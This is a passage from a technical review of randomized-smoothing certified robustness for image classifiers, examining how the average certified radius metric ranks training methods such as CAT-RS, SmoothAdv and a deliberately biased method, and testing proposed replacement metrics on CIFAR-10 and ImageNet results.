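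- SmoothMix (2021) combines an adversarial search with mixup, which trains on blends of inputs, to calibrate the confidence of the smoothed classifier.
- CAT-RS, which Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) proposed in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, draws four noisy copies of each image and counts how many the network gets right. If it gets some wrong, CAT-RS tends to leave the copies with the largest losses out of training. If it gets all four right, CAT-RS adds a search for nearby noise that would cause an error.

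CAT-RS explicitly requires less robustness on images that are hard to classify. Jeong and colleagues designed it this way because making a classifier more robust on one input can reduce its accuracy on others. They argue that a network forced to fit the most damaging noise on hard images would have to memorise it and would generalise worse.

### When ACR decides the comparison

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from 2020 to 2024. Ten customise the model and claim the state of the art. Eight of those ten use ACR, and seven claim the state of the art without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The survey shows how often claims of progress depend on a score to rank methods whose certified accuracy curves cross, but it doesn't show that ACR led anyone to train a network differently.

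Results in the Consistency paper come closer to showing that. Jeong and Shin report results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for two strengths of their penalty and two versions of SmoothAdv. One SmoothAdv network uses a fixed configuration, and the other is the best of the many that Salman and colleagues had released. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Method at σ = 0.5 | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
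|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 64.8 | 50.9 | 36.4 | 22.8 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| SmoothAdv, fixed configuration | 0.689 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 33.6 | 21.8 |
| SmoothAdv, after search | 0.717 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 |

Doubling λ raises ACR by 0.012 but lowers accuracy at r = 0 by 5.8 points. The SmoothAdv network with the higher ACR is 11.3 points less accurate than the other. Tuning these methods by ACR therefore selects the network that is worse at small radii. Jeong and Shin use λ = 20 both when they claim to surpass the best SmoothAdv model in ACR and when they compare training times.

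With a still larger λ, ordinary training can produce something close to the constant classifier of Sun and colleagues' theorem. In tests on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), Jeong and Shin found that with λ = 40 the network often learned to return the largest certifiable radius for any input, while its accuracy fell to chance. They regard this as desirable in a parameter that trades accuracy for robustness, because it shows that λ covers the whole range.

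A lead in ACR is also easy to overstate. Jeong and colleagues write that, at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS improves on the ACR of the previous best model, SmoothMix, from 0.773 to 0.815. But SmoothAdv scores 0.790 in their own table, and Jeong and Shin had reached 0.799 two years earlier by adding the consistency penalty to SmoothAdv. CAT-RS leads that earlier result by 0.016, compared with 0.042 over SmoothMix.

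### Different scores for the same method

Leads of this size are hard to interpret because a method's score varies from paper to paper. In the figures quoted earlier from Zhai and colleagues, MACER led SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25 by 0.556 to 0.538. Jeong and Shin could not reproduce the released MACER models' scores and traced the difference to the test images. The official code used 500 consecutive CIFAR-10 images by default. On all 10,000 test images, MACER scores 0.531 and SmoothAdv 0.544, so the order reverses.

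The Consistency paper may have a similar problem. At σ = 1.0 it reports an ACR of 0.542 for Gaussian training, while the CAT-RS paper reports 0.511. All ten accuracies in the Consistency paper's Gaussian row are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be with 500 test images, and so are all ten in its row for SmoothAdv with a fixed configuration. If the last digits were equally likely to be odd or even, each row would have about a one in a thousand chance of containing only multiples of 0.2%.

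ImageNet results are usually computed on 500 test images. Jeong and Shin report an ACR of 1.008 for their method at σ = 1.0, while Jeong and colleagues report 0.982 for the same method and σ. The two figures differ by 0.026, slightly more than the lead of CAT-RS over SmoothMix in Jeong and colleagues' table (1.071 to 1.047). The published curve for CAT-RS implies that the radii of individual images have a standard deviation of about 1.5, so an ACR from 500 randomly chosen images has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly ±0.13. Telling methods this close apart would require comparing their radii image by image.

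### What happens to hard inputs

Sun and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of every test image to measure its p_A, then plotted the distribution of p_A for networks trained in different ways, at three noise levels on CIFAR-10 and also on ImageNet. Networks trained with the later methods give more images a p_A near 1, and more a p_A near 0, than networks trained with Gaussian noise.

At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 23.0 per cent of the images have a p_A between 0.5 and 0.841 with Gaussian training, compared with 11.8 per cent with CAT-RS. CAT-RS has more images both above and below that range.

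The distribution of p_A shows that more images end up below one half under CAT-RS, but not whether these images were already hard under Gaussian training. Testing the claim that a method reduces p_A on hard inputs requires comparing each image's p_A under both methods, for the images that are hard under Gaussian training. The drops that matter to users are those from just above one half to below it. A drop from 0.4 to 0.1 changes nothing for them, since the smoothed classifier is wrong or abstains either way.

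The second measurement concerns training. For networks trained at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues computed each image's gradient, which is the direction and size of the change it would make to the network's parameters, and averaged the gradient lengths separately for easy and hard images. Here "easy" means any image with p_A above 0.5, a much broader group than the near-unanimous images that dominate ACR.

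| Method | Easy / hard | Gradient norm, easy | Gradient norm, hard | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 0.45 | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | 0.78 | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 0.99 | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.74 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.00 | 5.60 | 5.62 | 0.68 |
| CAT-RS | 4.28 | 30.45 | 7.12 | 0.76 |

Plain training should produce a ratio below 1. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the network's output is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Its length is near 0 for a confident correct answer and approaches √2 for a confident wrong one, so hard images produce larger gradients. The high ratio for CAT-RS presumably comes from its loss, which adds a term for images whose noisy copies are all classified correctly and drops the worst copies of the others. If so, the measurement confirms the stated design of CAT-RS, and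 we learn little about ACR from it.

Gradient norms are a reasonable sign of explicit weighting, because doubling an image's weight in the loss doubles its gradient, but they are a poor measure of how much an image influences the final network. Large gradients that point in different directions cancel when training adds them up, and an average of norms does not reflect this. The norms were also measured on trained networks, after most of the learning had happened. And they compare one typical easy image with one typical hard image, although there are more easy ones. The training data has roughly four easy images for every hard one at this noise level, and at that ratio the easy group already has the larger total under Gaussian training, at 40 to 23.

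The ratio also does not rise steadily with ACR. SmoothAdv has a higher ratio but a lower ACR than both Consistency and SmoothMix. Only CAT-RS puts clearly more weight on easy images than on hard ones.

### A stronger baseline

Much of CAT-RS's accuracy loss at r = 0 does not appear in the paper that introduced it, because that paper used a weaker Gaussian baseline. Sun and colleagues trained their Gaussian networks with four noisy copies of each image per pass, as CAT-RS does. The Gaussian networks in the earlier papers apparently saw only one, since Jeong and Shin say that their two-copy method takes about twice as much computation as the baseline because of the additional sampling.

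| σ | ACR, one copy | ACR, four copies | ACR, CAT-RS | r = 0, one copy (%) | r = 0, four copies (%) | r = 0, CAT-RS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.424 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 76.6 | 81.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.757 | 65.7 | 68.7 | 62.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.511 | 0.534 | 0.815 | 47.1 | 51.5 | 43.2 |

At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS is only 0.3 points less accurate at r = 0 than a Gaussian network trained with one noisy copy of each image, but 5.0 points less accurate than one trained with four. Its gain in ACR is 0.138 over the first network and 0.076 over the second. The gain shrinks much less at the higher noise levels, by 16 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 8 per cent at σ = 1.0. Jeong and colleagues say that CAT-RS better maintains accuracy on low-confidence images. This is true at σ = 0.5 compared with SmoothMix, which has lower certified accuracy than CAT-RS at every radius, but not compared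 with well-trained Gaussian networks.

The stronger baseline is slow to train. On one GPU, Jeong and Shin measured 4.6 hours for Gaussian training with one copy, 8.7 hours for Consistency with two, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for SmoothAdv. If each further copy adds about four hours, Gaussian training with four would take around 17 hours, more than MACER.

The same difference explains a discrepancy within the paper by Sun and colleagues. Their main CIFAR-10 table gives Gaussian training an ACR of 0.562 at σ = 0.5, but the baseline row of their ablation (the experiment that adds the parts of their method one at a time) gives 0.525. That row exactly matches the Gaussian row in both earlier papers, in the ACR and in all eight non-zero accuracies. At the other two noise levels, the ablation repeats the four-copy figures from the main table, so the σ = 0.5 row almost certainly comes from the older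 one-copy network. The full method improves ACR by 0.235 over that row, but by 0.198 over the four-copy result in the main table.

### A method designed to neglect hard inputs

If focusing on easy inputs raises ACR, a simple training method that does this should score well. To test this on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues make three changes to Gaussian training.

1. Train normally for the first 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the data, with four noisy copies of each image.
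2. Estimate p_A for every training image from 100 noisy copies, and permanently discard the images below a threshold (0.5 at σ = 0.25, and 0.4 at the other noise levels). This leaves 91, 80 and 58 per cent of the training set at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Each later pass still draws as many images as before, by repeating some of those that remain.
3. Every ten passes, estimate p_A again from 16 copies and draw images with larger approximate radii more often.
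4. For each noisy copy that the network classifies correctly, look for similar noise of the same length that causes an error, and train on that noise instead. Noise that already causes an error stays as it is.

As the formula is printed, the weights in the third step make training draw an easy image at most 1.64 times as often as a hard one that remained after the second step. An image's weight is the larger of 1 and Φ⁻¹(p̂)/Φ⁻¹(0.75), where p̂ is a lower confidence bound from the 16 copies with a failure probability of 0.1. If all 16 copies agree, p̂ is 0.866 and the weight is 1.64. If 15 agree, the weight is about 1.13, and if 14 or fewer agree, it is 1.

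The fourth step searches for noise that causes an error, because random noise rarely does so on easy images. If an image has a p_A of 0.999, a network that sees four noisy copies in each of 150 passes will misclassify fewer than one of the 600 on average, which leaves it little to learn from. The search can find an error in a few steps. Each step moves the noise a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, then rescales it to its original length. Sun and colleagues justify the rescaling by proving that Gaussian noise vectors of equal length have equal probability density. The selected noise is still not typical, because its direction was chosen adversarially and random draws would almost never produce it. CAT-RS keeps its search inside a small ball around the original noise, whereas this search can in principle reach any noise vector of the same length. In practice, six steps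 of 0.25 at σ = 0.5 move the noise by at most about 1.5, which is small compared with its length of around 27.7.

The resulting ACRs are 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. On ImageNet, the method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training is 85 to 97 per cent of the gain from the best earlier methods.

Sun and colleagues also report mean ACRs over three training runs with different seeds. The means and standard deviations are 0.5613 ± 0.0022 at σ = 0.25, 0.7587 ± 0.0011 at σ = 0.5 and 0.8434 ± 0.0003 at σ = 1.0. The mean is slightly below the CAT-RS score at σ = 0.25 and 0.0017 above it at σ = 0.5. These two results are ties, because 0.0017 is only about one and a half standard deviations and the CAT-RS score comes from a single network whose variation is unknown. The lead of 0.028 at σ = 1.0 is far too large to be due to the seed.

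Tuning matters at σ = 0.5 as well. The appendix varies the discard time, the threshold, the step size and the number of search steps, one at a time. Of these 18 settings, two exceed CAT-RS's average certified radius of 0.757 and a third equals it. A tie is enough, though, since the aim was to show that a method that ignores part of the training data can match one designed for robustness.

The ImageNet version is a weaker test of that idea. To save time, Sun and colleagues left out the resampling step, and they discarded only images whose p_A, estimated with a previously trained network, was below 0.2 (0.1 at σ = 1.0). Most of the hard images stayed in the training set, so more of the gain on ImageNet must come from the adversarial noise.

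### Which change costs accuracy

The ablation tests the changes that neglect hard images separately from the search for adversarial noise. The Gaussian row in the table below comes from the main comparison, so that every row uses four noisy copies. Accuracy at r = 0 is in per cent.

| Changes to Gaussian training | ACR, σ = 0.25 | r = 0 | ACR, σ = 0.5 | r = 0 | ACR, σ = 1.0 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
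| None | 0.486 | 81.3 | 0.562 | 68.7 | 0.534 | 51.5 |
| Discard | 0.515 | 81.2 | 0.627 | 68.4 | 0.665 | 46.8 |
| Resample | 0.512 | 81.3 | 0.662 | 68.1 | 0.695 | 49.9 |
| Discard and resample | 0.523 | 81.1 | 0.672 | 68.5 | 0.736 | 48.8 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.537 | 76.7 | 0.701 | 63.4 | 0.690 | 47.3 |
| Resample and adversarial noise | 0.554 | 75.0 | 0.741 | 56.1 | 0.818 | 39.7 |
| All three | 0.564 | 76.6 | 0.760 | 59.3 | 0.844 | 42.0 |

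Discarding hard images lowers certified accuracy at r = 0 by only 0.1 and 0.3 points at the two lower noise levels, but by 4.7 points at σ = 1.0, where it removes 42 per cent of the training set. Compared with the leftover baseline of 65.7 per cent at σ = 0.5, discarding would appear to raise accuracy by 2.7 points.

Discarding and resampling together produce between 49 and 72 per cent of the gain in ACR that CAT-RS achieves over Gaussian training, so focusing on easy inputs does raise ACR considerably. But the loss in accuracy that Sun and colleagues expect hardly appears in these rows. At σ = 0.5, the network trained with both changes loses 0.2 points at r = 0, which is within seed variation, and beats Gaussian training at every larger radius. It certifies 60.1 per cent of the images at r = 0.25 (against 57.6) and 32.4 per cent at r = 1.0 (against 23.7). The same holds at σ = 0.25. Even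 at σ = 1.0, r = 0 is the only reported radius at which it does worse than Gaussian training.

The larger loss comes from the adversarial noise. Used alone, it lowers accuracy at r = 0 by 4.6, 5.3 and 4.2 points, although it does not change noise that already causes an error. When resampling and adversarial noise are both in use, discarding the hard images raises accuracy at r = 0 by 1.6, 3.2 and 2.3 points. This fits the reasoning behind CAT-RS, that training a network to fit hopeless examples can hurt its performance on others, but not the simpler view that every gain on easy inputs requires a loss on hard ones.

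Discarding a training image is also different from giving up accuracy on a test image. At σ = 0.25, the discarded 9 per cent are images that the network still misclassified under most noise after 60 passes, and few of them would probably have helped it classify new images. Discarding them may still lower p_A on test images where it was already below one half, but certified accuracy would not show this at any radius r ≥ 0.

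At σ = 0.5, using four search steps instead of six brings the deliberately biased method even closer to CAT-RS, with an ACR of 0.752. Its certified accuracies at r = 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are 62.0, 50.9, 38.6 and 26.3 per cent, against 62.3, 50.5, 38.5 and 27.1 for CAT-RS. Over all eight radii up to 1.75, the two curves never differ by more than 0.9 points. This agreement is better evidence of replication than two similar averages. It also weakens the case against ACR in particular, because any score computed from these certified accuracy curves would rate the two networks about equally, even if one of them was trained irresponsibly.

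### Whether the field has made progress

The trade-off appeared before ACR did, which makes it harder to argue that ACR caused it. Salman and colleagues published SmoothAdv in 2019, a year before Zhai and colleagues introduced ACR. At σ = 0.5, SmoothAdv's accuracy is 3.4 points lower than that of Gaussian training at r = 0 and 10.0 points higher at r = 1.0. Training against adversarial changes seems to produce this trade-off whichever score researchers use. ACR probably matters more later, when researchers choose between settings and decide which results to present as the best, as with the two values of λ.

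Sun and colleagues say that the field has made progress, since existing methods and their own raise certified accuracy at large radii. They object to treating a higher ACR as general progress, because many of the methods do worse than Gaussian training at small radii.

Some gains also appear at small radii. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS certifies 68.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.25, against 66.7 for Gaussian training with four copies, and its lead grows to 8.8 points at r = 0.5 and 15.8 at r = 0.75. Gaussian training is ahead only at r = 0 among the radii in the table. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, the rounded accuracies reported by Jeong and colleagues show CAT-RS equal to Gaussian training at r = 0 and r = 0.5 and ahead from r = 1.0 onwards. The ImageNet result is an exception to the claim that all the methods lose accuracy on hard inputs, though with 500 test images the tie at r = 0 could hide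 a difference of a few points in either direction.

Jeong and colleagues also tested the methods on images degraded by blur, fog, compression and similar faults. At σ = 0.25, averaged over 15 types of corruption, CAT-RS was 70.1 per cent accurate at r = 0, against 68.8 for MACER and 64.4 for Gaussian training. Accuracy at r = 0 doesn't depend on how large the radii are, so large radii on easy inputs cannot explain the difference. But the Gaussian network is again the one-copy version, which is 4.7 points less accurate on clean images than the four-copy version, so a fairer baseline might close much of the gap.

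The value of a larger radius on an easy input depends on the application. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS makes 640 fewer correct predictions than Gaussian training on 10,000 images, but certifies 1,480 more images at r = 1.0. This tradeoff is good if attackers perturb random inputs by about that much, but bad if attacks are rare or small, because CAT-RS loses correct predictions even on unperturbed images. An attacker who can choose which input to perturb will look for one without a certificate, and CAT-RS still leaves more than 60 per cent of the images uncertified at r = 1.0.

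Large radii could also reduce human work in a system that acts on an answer only when the certified radius is at least 1.0 and passes everything else to a person. CAT-RS would pass on fewer images, but a wrong answer can also have a large radius. Some images with a very low correct-class probability get nearly unanimous votes for a single wrong class, and the system would act on those too. CAT-RS has more images with a p_A near 0, so it may make more of these errors. Choosing a training method for this system would require knowing the share of images with a wrong answer and a radius of at least 1.0, which neither certified accuracy nor ACR measures.

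The inputs on which a method loses accuracy may also have something in common. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that has a high ACR but never learns certain difficult faces, and in a summary for general readers they warn that neglecting hard data could lead to unfairness. Their measurements count images without grouping them by class or person, so they show how many inputs are lost but not whether the losses fall on one group. A first test would be to compare accuracy at r = 0 for each class under Gaussian training and CAT-RS, which would need no further certification runs.

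## Testing the proposed replacements: best accuracy per radius and the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for ACR. If everyone uses the same sample budget and failure probability, they recommend best-over-σ accuracy. If these settings vary, for example because a laboratory can process 100,000 noisy copies per image and a phone only 100, they recommend publishing the p_A distribution, measured once with a large budget. An earlier version of their paper recommended only certified accuracy at several radii and left better metrics to future work.

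Both proposals keep information that an average discards. It is less clear whether they would change which training methods rank highest, but the results reported with the proposals can be used to test this.

### Converting to a smaller sample budget

Sun and colleagues give an example using the method they designed to neglect hard inputs, called the biased method below. At σ = 1.0, with N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, it certifies 36.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images at r = 0.5. They estimate the result for N = 100 and α = 0.01, without running the network again, as follows.

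1. A radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 requires a lower bound on p_A of at least Φ(0.5) = 0.691.
2. With 100 copies, 81 is the smallest number of agreeing copies for which the Clopper–Pearson bound reaches 0.691, so they take the required p_A to be 0.81.
3. In the p_A distribution, 31.6 per cent of the images have a p_A of at least 0.81, so this is the expected certified accuracy.

The settings that need less compute therefore lower accuracy by about 5 points. Interpolating between the radii in Sun and colleagues' accuracy table gives 32.6 per cent instead of 31.6. Based on the neighbouring columns, the actual value could be anywhere from 31.1 to 33.9, and the 32.6 and 31.6 figures may come from different training runs.

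The third step treats 0.81 as a sharp limit, although chance decides which inputs near it pass. An input with a p_A of exactly 0.81 gets at least 81 agreeing copies only 56 per cent of the time. At a p_A of 0.85 the chance is 89 per cent, and at 0.77 it is still 21 per cent. A better estimate adds up these chances over all m test inputs:

expected certified accuracy at r = (1/m) Σ P(Binomial(N, p_i) ≥ K_r),

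where p_i is the correct-class probability of input i and K_r is the smallest count whose lower bound reaches Φ(r/σ).

With the interpolated distribution, this sum gives 32.8 per cent, only 0.2 points more than the lookup. Similar numbers of images have a p_A just above and just below 0.81, so the unexpected passes and failures nearly cancel. They cancel less well near the radius cap. At r = 1.5, 99 of the 100 copies must agree, and the lookup at p_A = 0.99 gives about 18 per cent. The sum gives about 19.5 per cent, because an image with a p_A of 0.98 still passes 40 per cent of the time.

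The conversion can also change how two methods compare. At σ = 1.0 and r = 0.5, Gaussian training and the biased method both certify 36.5 per cent with the large budget. With N = 100 and α = 0.01, the sum gives about 27 per cent for Gaussian training and 33 per cent for the biased method. At r = 0, Gaussian training's lead shrinks from 9.5 points to less than 4. Gaussian training loses more at both radii because more of its images have a p_A only slightly above what the large budget requires. Someone choosing a network for a phone could not see these changes in a table computed with 100,000 copies.

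Seferis and colleagues do not predict the loss at any particular radius, because the p_A distribution differs between models and datasets and does not follow a known family. They limit the average loss over all thresholds to about 26 points for N = 100 and α = 0.01, assuming that few inputs have a p_A below 0.7. With the measured distribution, the loss at r = 0.5 is about 4 points for the biased method and 9 for Gaussian training, even though more than a third of the images have a p_A below 0.7 under either method.

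The distribution gives the certified accuracy only for budgets well below the one that produced it, although Sun and colleagues say it does so for any certification setting. At σ = 0.25, a million copies would bring r = 1.0 within the cap, but an image needs a p_A of about 0.99997 to reach that radius. Such an image produces three disagreements on average in 100,000 copies, and sometimes none. An image with no disagreements could have a p_A of 0.99998 or 0.9999999, and the recorded counts would be the same in either case.

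Using few copies per input also blurs the measured distribution of p_A. With the 200 copies that Li used for language models, an input with a p_A of 0.75 typically shows an agreement rate from 0.69 to 0.81. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution measured with few copies would need a correction, which they leave to future work. Their second proposal therefore requires someone to measure the distribution with many copies at least once. That is realistic for CIFAR-10 networks, but much less so for models with billions of parameters, whose users have the greatest need to convert results from one number of copies to another.

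### Recovering the distribution from a published curve

Older papers rarely give the p_A distribution, but a reader can recover part of it from a certified accuracy curve by reversing the same steps. The reader chooses a probability, computes the radius that an input with this p_A would get under the published settings, and finds the certified accuracy at that radius. For p_A = 0.9 at σ = 0.5, 90,000 agreeing copies out of 100,000 give a lower bound of 0.897 and a radius of 0.63. CAT-RS certifies 50.5 per cent of the images at r = 0.5 and 44.6 per cent at r = 0.75, so by interpolation about 47 per cent have a p_A of 0.9 or more. The same calculation gives about 40 per cent for Gaussian training.

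A plotted curve gives the distribution of p_A at every radius up to the cap, but a table gives it at only a few points. At σ = 0.25, the four usable columns give it at probabilities of 0.5, 0.841, 0.977 and 0.9987. No published curve distinguishes between inputs with a p_A below 0.5, because they all fail at every radius. The evidence that later training methods push hard inputs towards a p_A of zero therefore had to come from new measurements.

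### When one model counts as better

Sun and colleagues also compare distributions, calling one model better than another only if its share of inputs is at least as high at every probability from 0.5 to 1. If the curves cross in that range, neither model is better. On CIFAR-10, they can order these pairs of methods, including two whose order follows from the others.

| σ | Better method | Worse methods |
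|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Biased method | CAT-RS, Consistency, SmoothAdv |
| 0.25 | CAT-RS | Consistency, SmoothAdv |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | SmoothMix |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | SmoothMix, MACER |
| 1.0 | Biased method | MACER |

Seven methods make 21 pairs at each noise level, or 63 in total, and the rule orders nine of them. Sun and colleagues present their list of these pairs as examples, but their accuracy table shows that it is complete. In each of the other 54 pairs, each method has the higher certified accuracy at one or more of the listed radii. Gaussian training has the highest accuracy at r = 0 for every σ and the lowest at large radii, so it is in none of the nine pairs, and the rule can't be used to tell whether a later method improves on it.

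Some of the nine results are fragile. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.75, the biased method scores 48.3 per cent and CAT-RS scores 48.2 per cent, but the biased method's average over three training runs is 48.15 per cent, which would reverse the order. At σ = 0.5 and r = 1.75, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix by 0.1 points. The most secure result is the biased method's lead over MACER at σ = 1.0, which is at least 1.8 points at every listed radius.

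When this rule orders two methods, any score must agree with it if the score averages a value over the inputs that is zero for p_A below 0.5 and never falls as p_A rises. ACR is such a score, so it agrees with the rule on all nine ordered pairs, and up to sampling error it would still agree with any other N and α. The biased method and CAT-RS could change places at σ = 0.5, when the number of copies fell to 100, only because their distributions cross. ACR also ranks the remaining 54 pairs, but those rankings depend on how it weights the radii.

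Researchers tuning a network often have to choose one setting even when the curves cross. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies models that predict angles, chooses one σ for each method by the largest area under the certified accuracy curve or the smallest mean error, citing fair comparison across radii. Readers hardly need a summary score to see its main result, since its method keeps 95 per cent accuracy at a radius of 0.15 while two alternatives fall to 39 and 2 per cent. But σ had to be chosen first, and a partial order would often have left that choice open.

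Reporting a few numbers instead of one is a possible compromise. *RRISE*, which trains a network to estimate radii without the usual sampling, reports the share of test inputs with a p_A between 0.5 and 0.75, along with their accuracy and average radius. One of its training objectives leaves two thirds of a test set in this range, which the paper treats as a warning sign. But the share is hard to interpret without the rest of the distribution. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, interpolation gives about 15 per cent of the images in this range with Gaussian training and 7.5 per cent with CAT-RS. The smaller share is mostly not an improvement, because CAT-RS has 6.4 points more of the images below 0.5 and only about 1 point more above 0.75.

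The rule suits claims of general progress, where a single crossing is a good reason to narrow the claim. For choosing a network, it is better to name a radius or state how much each radius matters. Either choice gives a complete ranking, and readers can openly disagree with the choice.

### Ranking the methods by best-over-σ accuracy

The table below ranks all the methods at each radius by best-over-σ accuracy, in per cent, using Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for the three noise levels. They do not publish this ranking.

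| Method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
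| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Biased method | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

The biased method has the highest accuracy at every radius above zero, including 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25, which the table omits. At r = 0, Gaussian training is first and the biased method is fourth. When accuracy is averaged over three training runs, the biased method's lead shrinks to about 0.3 points at r = 0.25 and 0.1 at r = 0.5, and CAT-RS is ahead by 0.05 points at r = 0.75. The biased method still leads by at least about 0.6 points from r = 1.0 onwards.

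This replacement changes the ranking less than the criticism of ACR might suggest. At r = 0.5, the seven methods rank in the same order as by ACR at σ = 0.25. At r = 1.0, the order is the same as by ACR at σ = 0.5, except that MACER and SmoothAdv swap places. The main differences are at small radii, where a reader comparing only averages would overlook MACER's strength. It ranks sixth by ACR at σ = 0.25 but second at both r = 0 and r = 0.25.

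### What the biased method's lead means

If a method built to exploit ACR also wins under the replacement, the replacement may share ACR's bias. The p_A values required for certification support this suspicion. At r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, all seven methods do best with σ = 0.25, where an image needs a p_A of 0.841 and 0.977 respectively. At every nonzero radius, each method reaches its best accuracy at a noise level where the required p_A is at least 0.84. Except at r = 0, then, best-over-σ accuracy does not measure how many inputs have a p_A between 0.5 and 0.84, which includes the range where Gaussian training is strongest.

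Someone who wants protection at r = 0.5 and can choose σ has no reason to care about p_A at a noise level they will not use. An image with a p_A of 0.7 at σ = 0.5 has a radius of only 0.26, but it may have a much higher p_A, and a larger radius, at σ = 0.25, so whether an input is hard depends partly on the noise. At a fixed σ of 0.5, the biased method is the worst of the seven for p_A below 0.75, and it trails Gaussian training by 9.4 points at r = 0 and 2.8 at r = 0.25. When each method can use its best σ, the biased method trails by 4.7 points at r = 0 and leads by 2.4 at r = 0.25.

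In one ablation, the only change to Gaussian training is to draw images with larger radii more often, which is intended to favour easy inputs. Its best-over-σ accuracy equals that of Gaussian training at r = 0, at 81.3 per cent, and is higher at all ten other listed radii, by 2.7 points at r = 0.25 and 7.9 at r = 1.0. The two accuracy curves could still cross between r = 0 and r = 0.25, so these results do not quite prove that the modified training is at least as accurate at every radius.

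Sun and colleagues say that their biased method reaches its scores without training for robustness on the full data distribution. This describes the training accurately, but it doesn't imply that the trained networks lack general robustness. If general robustness means the share of test inputs certified at each radius, the ranking is stronger evidence against the claim that they lack it than against the metric. The method does lower certified accuracy, but only at very small radii. In their later paper, *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues treat the method in much the same way, using their earlier network as the "strong expert" for σ = 1.0 because of its performance at large radii.

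The criticism still holds if general robustness means that a model is robust on every recognisable group of inputs. Neither best accuracy per radius nor the distribution of p_A can test this, because both count inputs without recording which ones they are.

### Where the p_A distribution falls short

Networks with different noise levels σ have to be compared by radius, because comparing their p_A distributions is misleading. With CAT-RS, 68.1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images have a p_A of at least 0.841 at σ = 0.25, and 31.0 per cent do at σ = 1.0. The higher share does not make the σ = 0.25 network better, since a p_A of 0.841 guarantees a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25 and 1.0 at σ = 1.0. The ordering rule would favour low noise if it were applied across noise levels, for the same reason that ACR/σ does.

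The distribution also has to use the probability of the correct class. Sun and colleagues formally define p_A as the probability of the most likely class, but their plots cannot show that quantity, because their curves include many images near zero and the most likely of ten classes always has a probability of at least 0.1. CERTIFY counts votes for the class it selects, so when that class is wrong, its usual output does not contain the correct-class probability. Measuring the part of the distribution below 0.5 therefore requires a separate count of the votes for the correct class.

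The plot shows that part, but the ordering rule does not use it. A training method that raised p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 on a fifth of the images would not rank any higher under the rule, so Sun and colleagues' objection that ACR gives no credit for progress on the hardest inputs also applies to their own rule.

When a certificate uses the runner-up class, p_A alone does not determine the radius. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) computes its radius from a lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, using a different formula from Cohen and colleagues'. Even with the original two-class formula, an input with a p_A of 0.7 has a radius of 0.52σ if the runner-up's probability is 0.3, and 1.08σ if it is 0.05. The conversions would need the joint distribution of the two probabilities, and inputs with a p_A below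 0.5 could count as certified.

The language model that Seferis and colleagues use to judge replies can also distort the distribution. If it mistakes one class for the other with probability ε, and the true probability is p, the expected share of votes is q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. With ε = 0.05, an input with a true p of 1 gets only 95 per cent of the votes, so the measured distribution ends near 0.95. Seferis and colleagues prove that q is still a lower bound for p as long as ε is below one half and the lower bound on q exceeds one half. But two models scored by different judges could have different measured distributions even if their replies were equally consistent.

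When a system chooses σ for each input, p_A alone no longer determines the radius. An image with a p_A of 0.9987 at σ = 0.25 and another with a p_A of 0.773 at σ = 1.0 both have a classification radius of 0.75, but plotting their p_A values in one distribution would make the first look far more robust. In dual smoothing, the vote on σ can reduce the radius further. To diagnose their system, Sun and colleagues plot two other distributions. One shows how much classification radius each image loses through a poor choice of σ. The other shows the difference between the certified radii for classification and for the vote on σ, and therefore how often the vote on σ limits the overall radius.

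## Writing and checking a results table

Researchers have much less room to pick a favourable ranking if they fix the radius of interest and σ before seeing the test results and include enough detail in their tables for readers to recompute the scores.

### The procedure, in order

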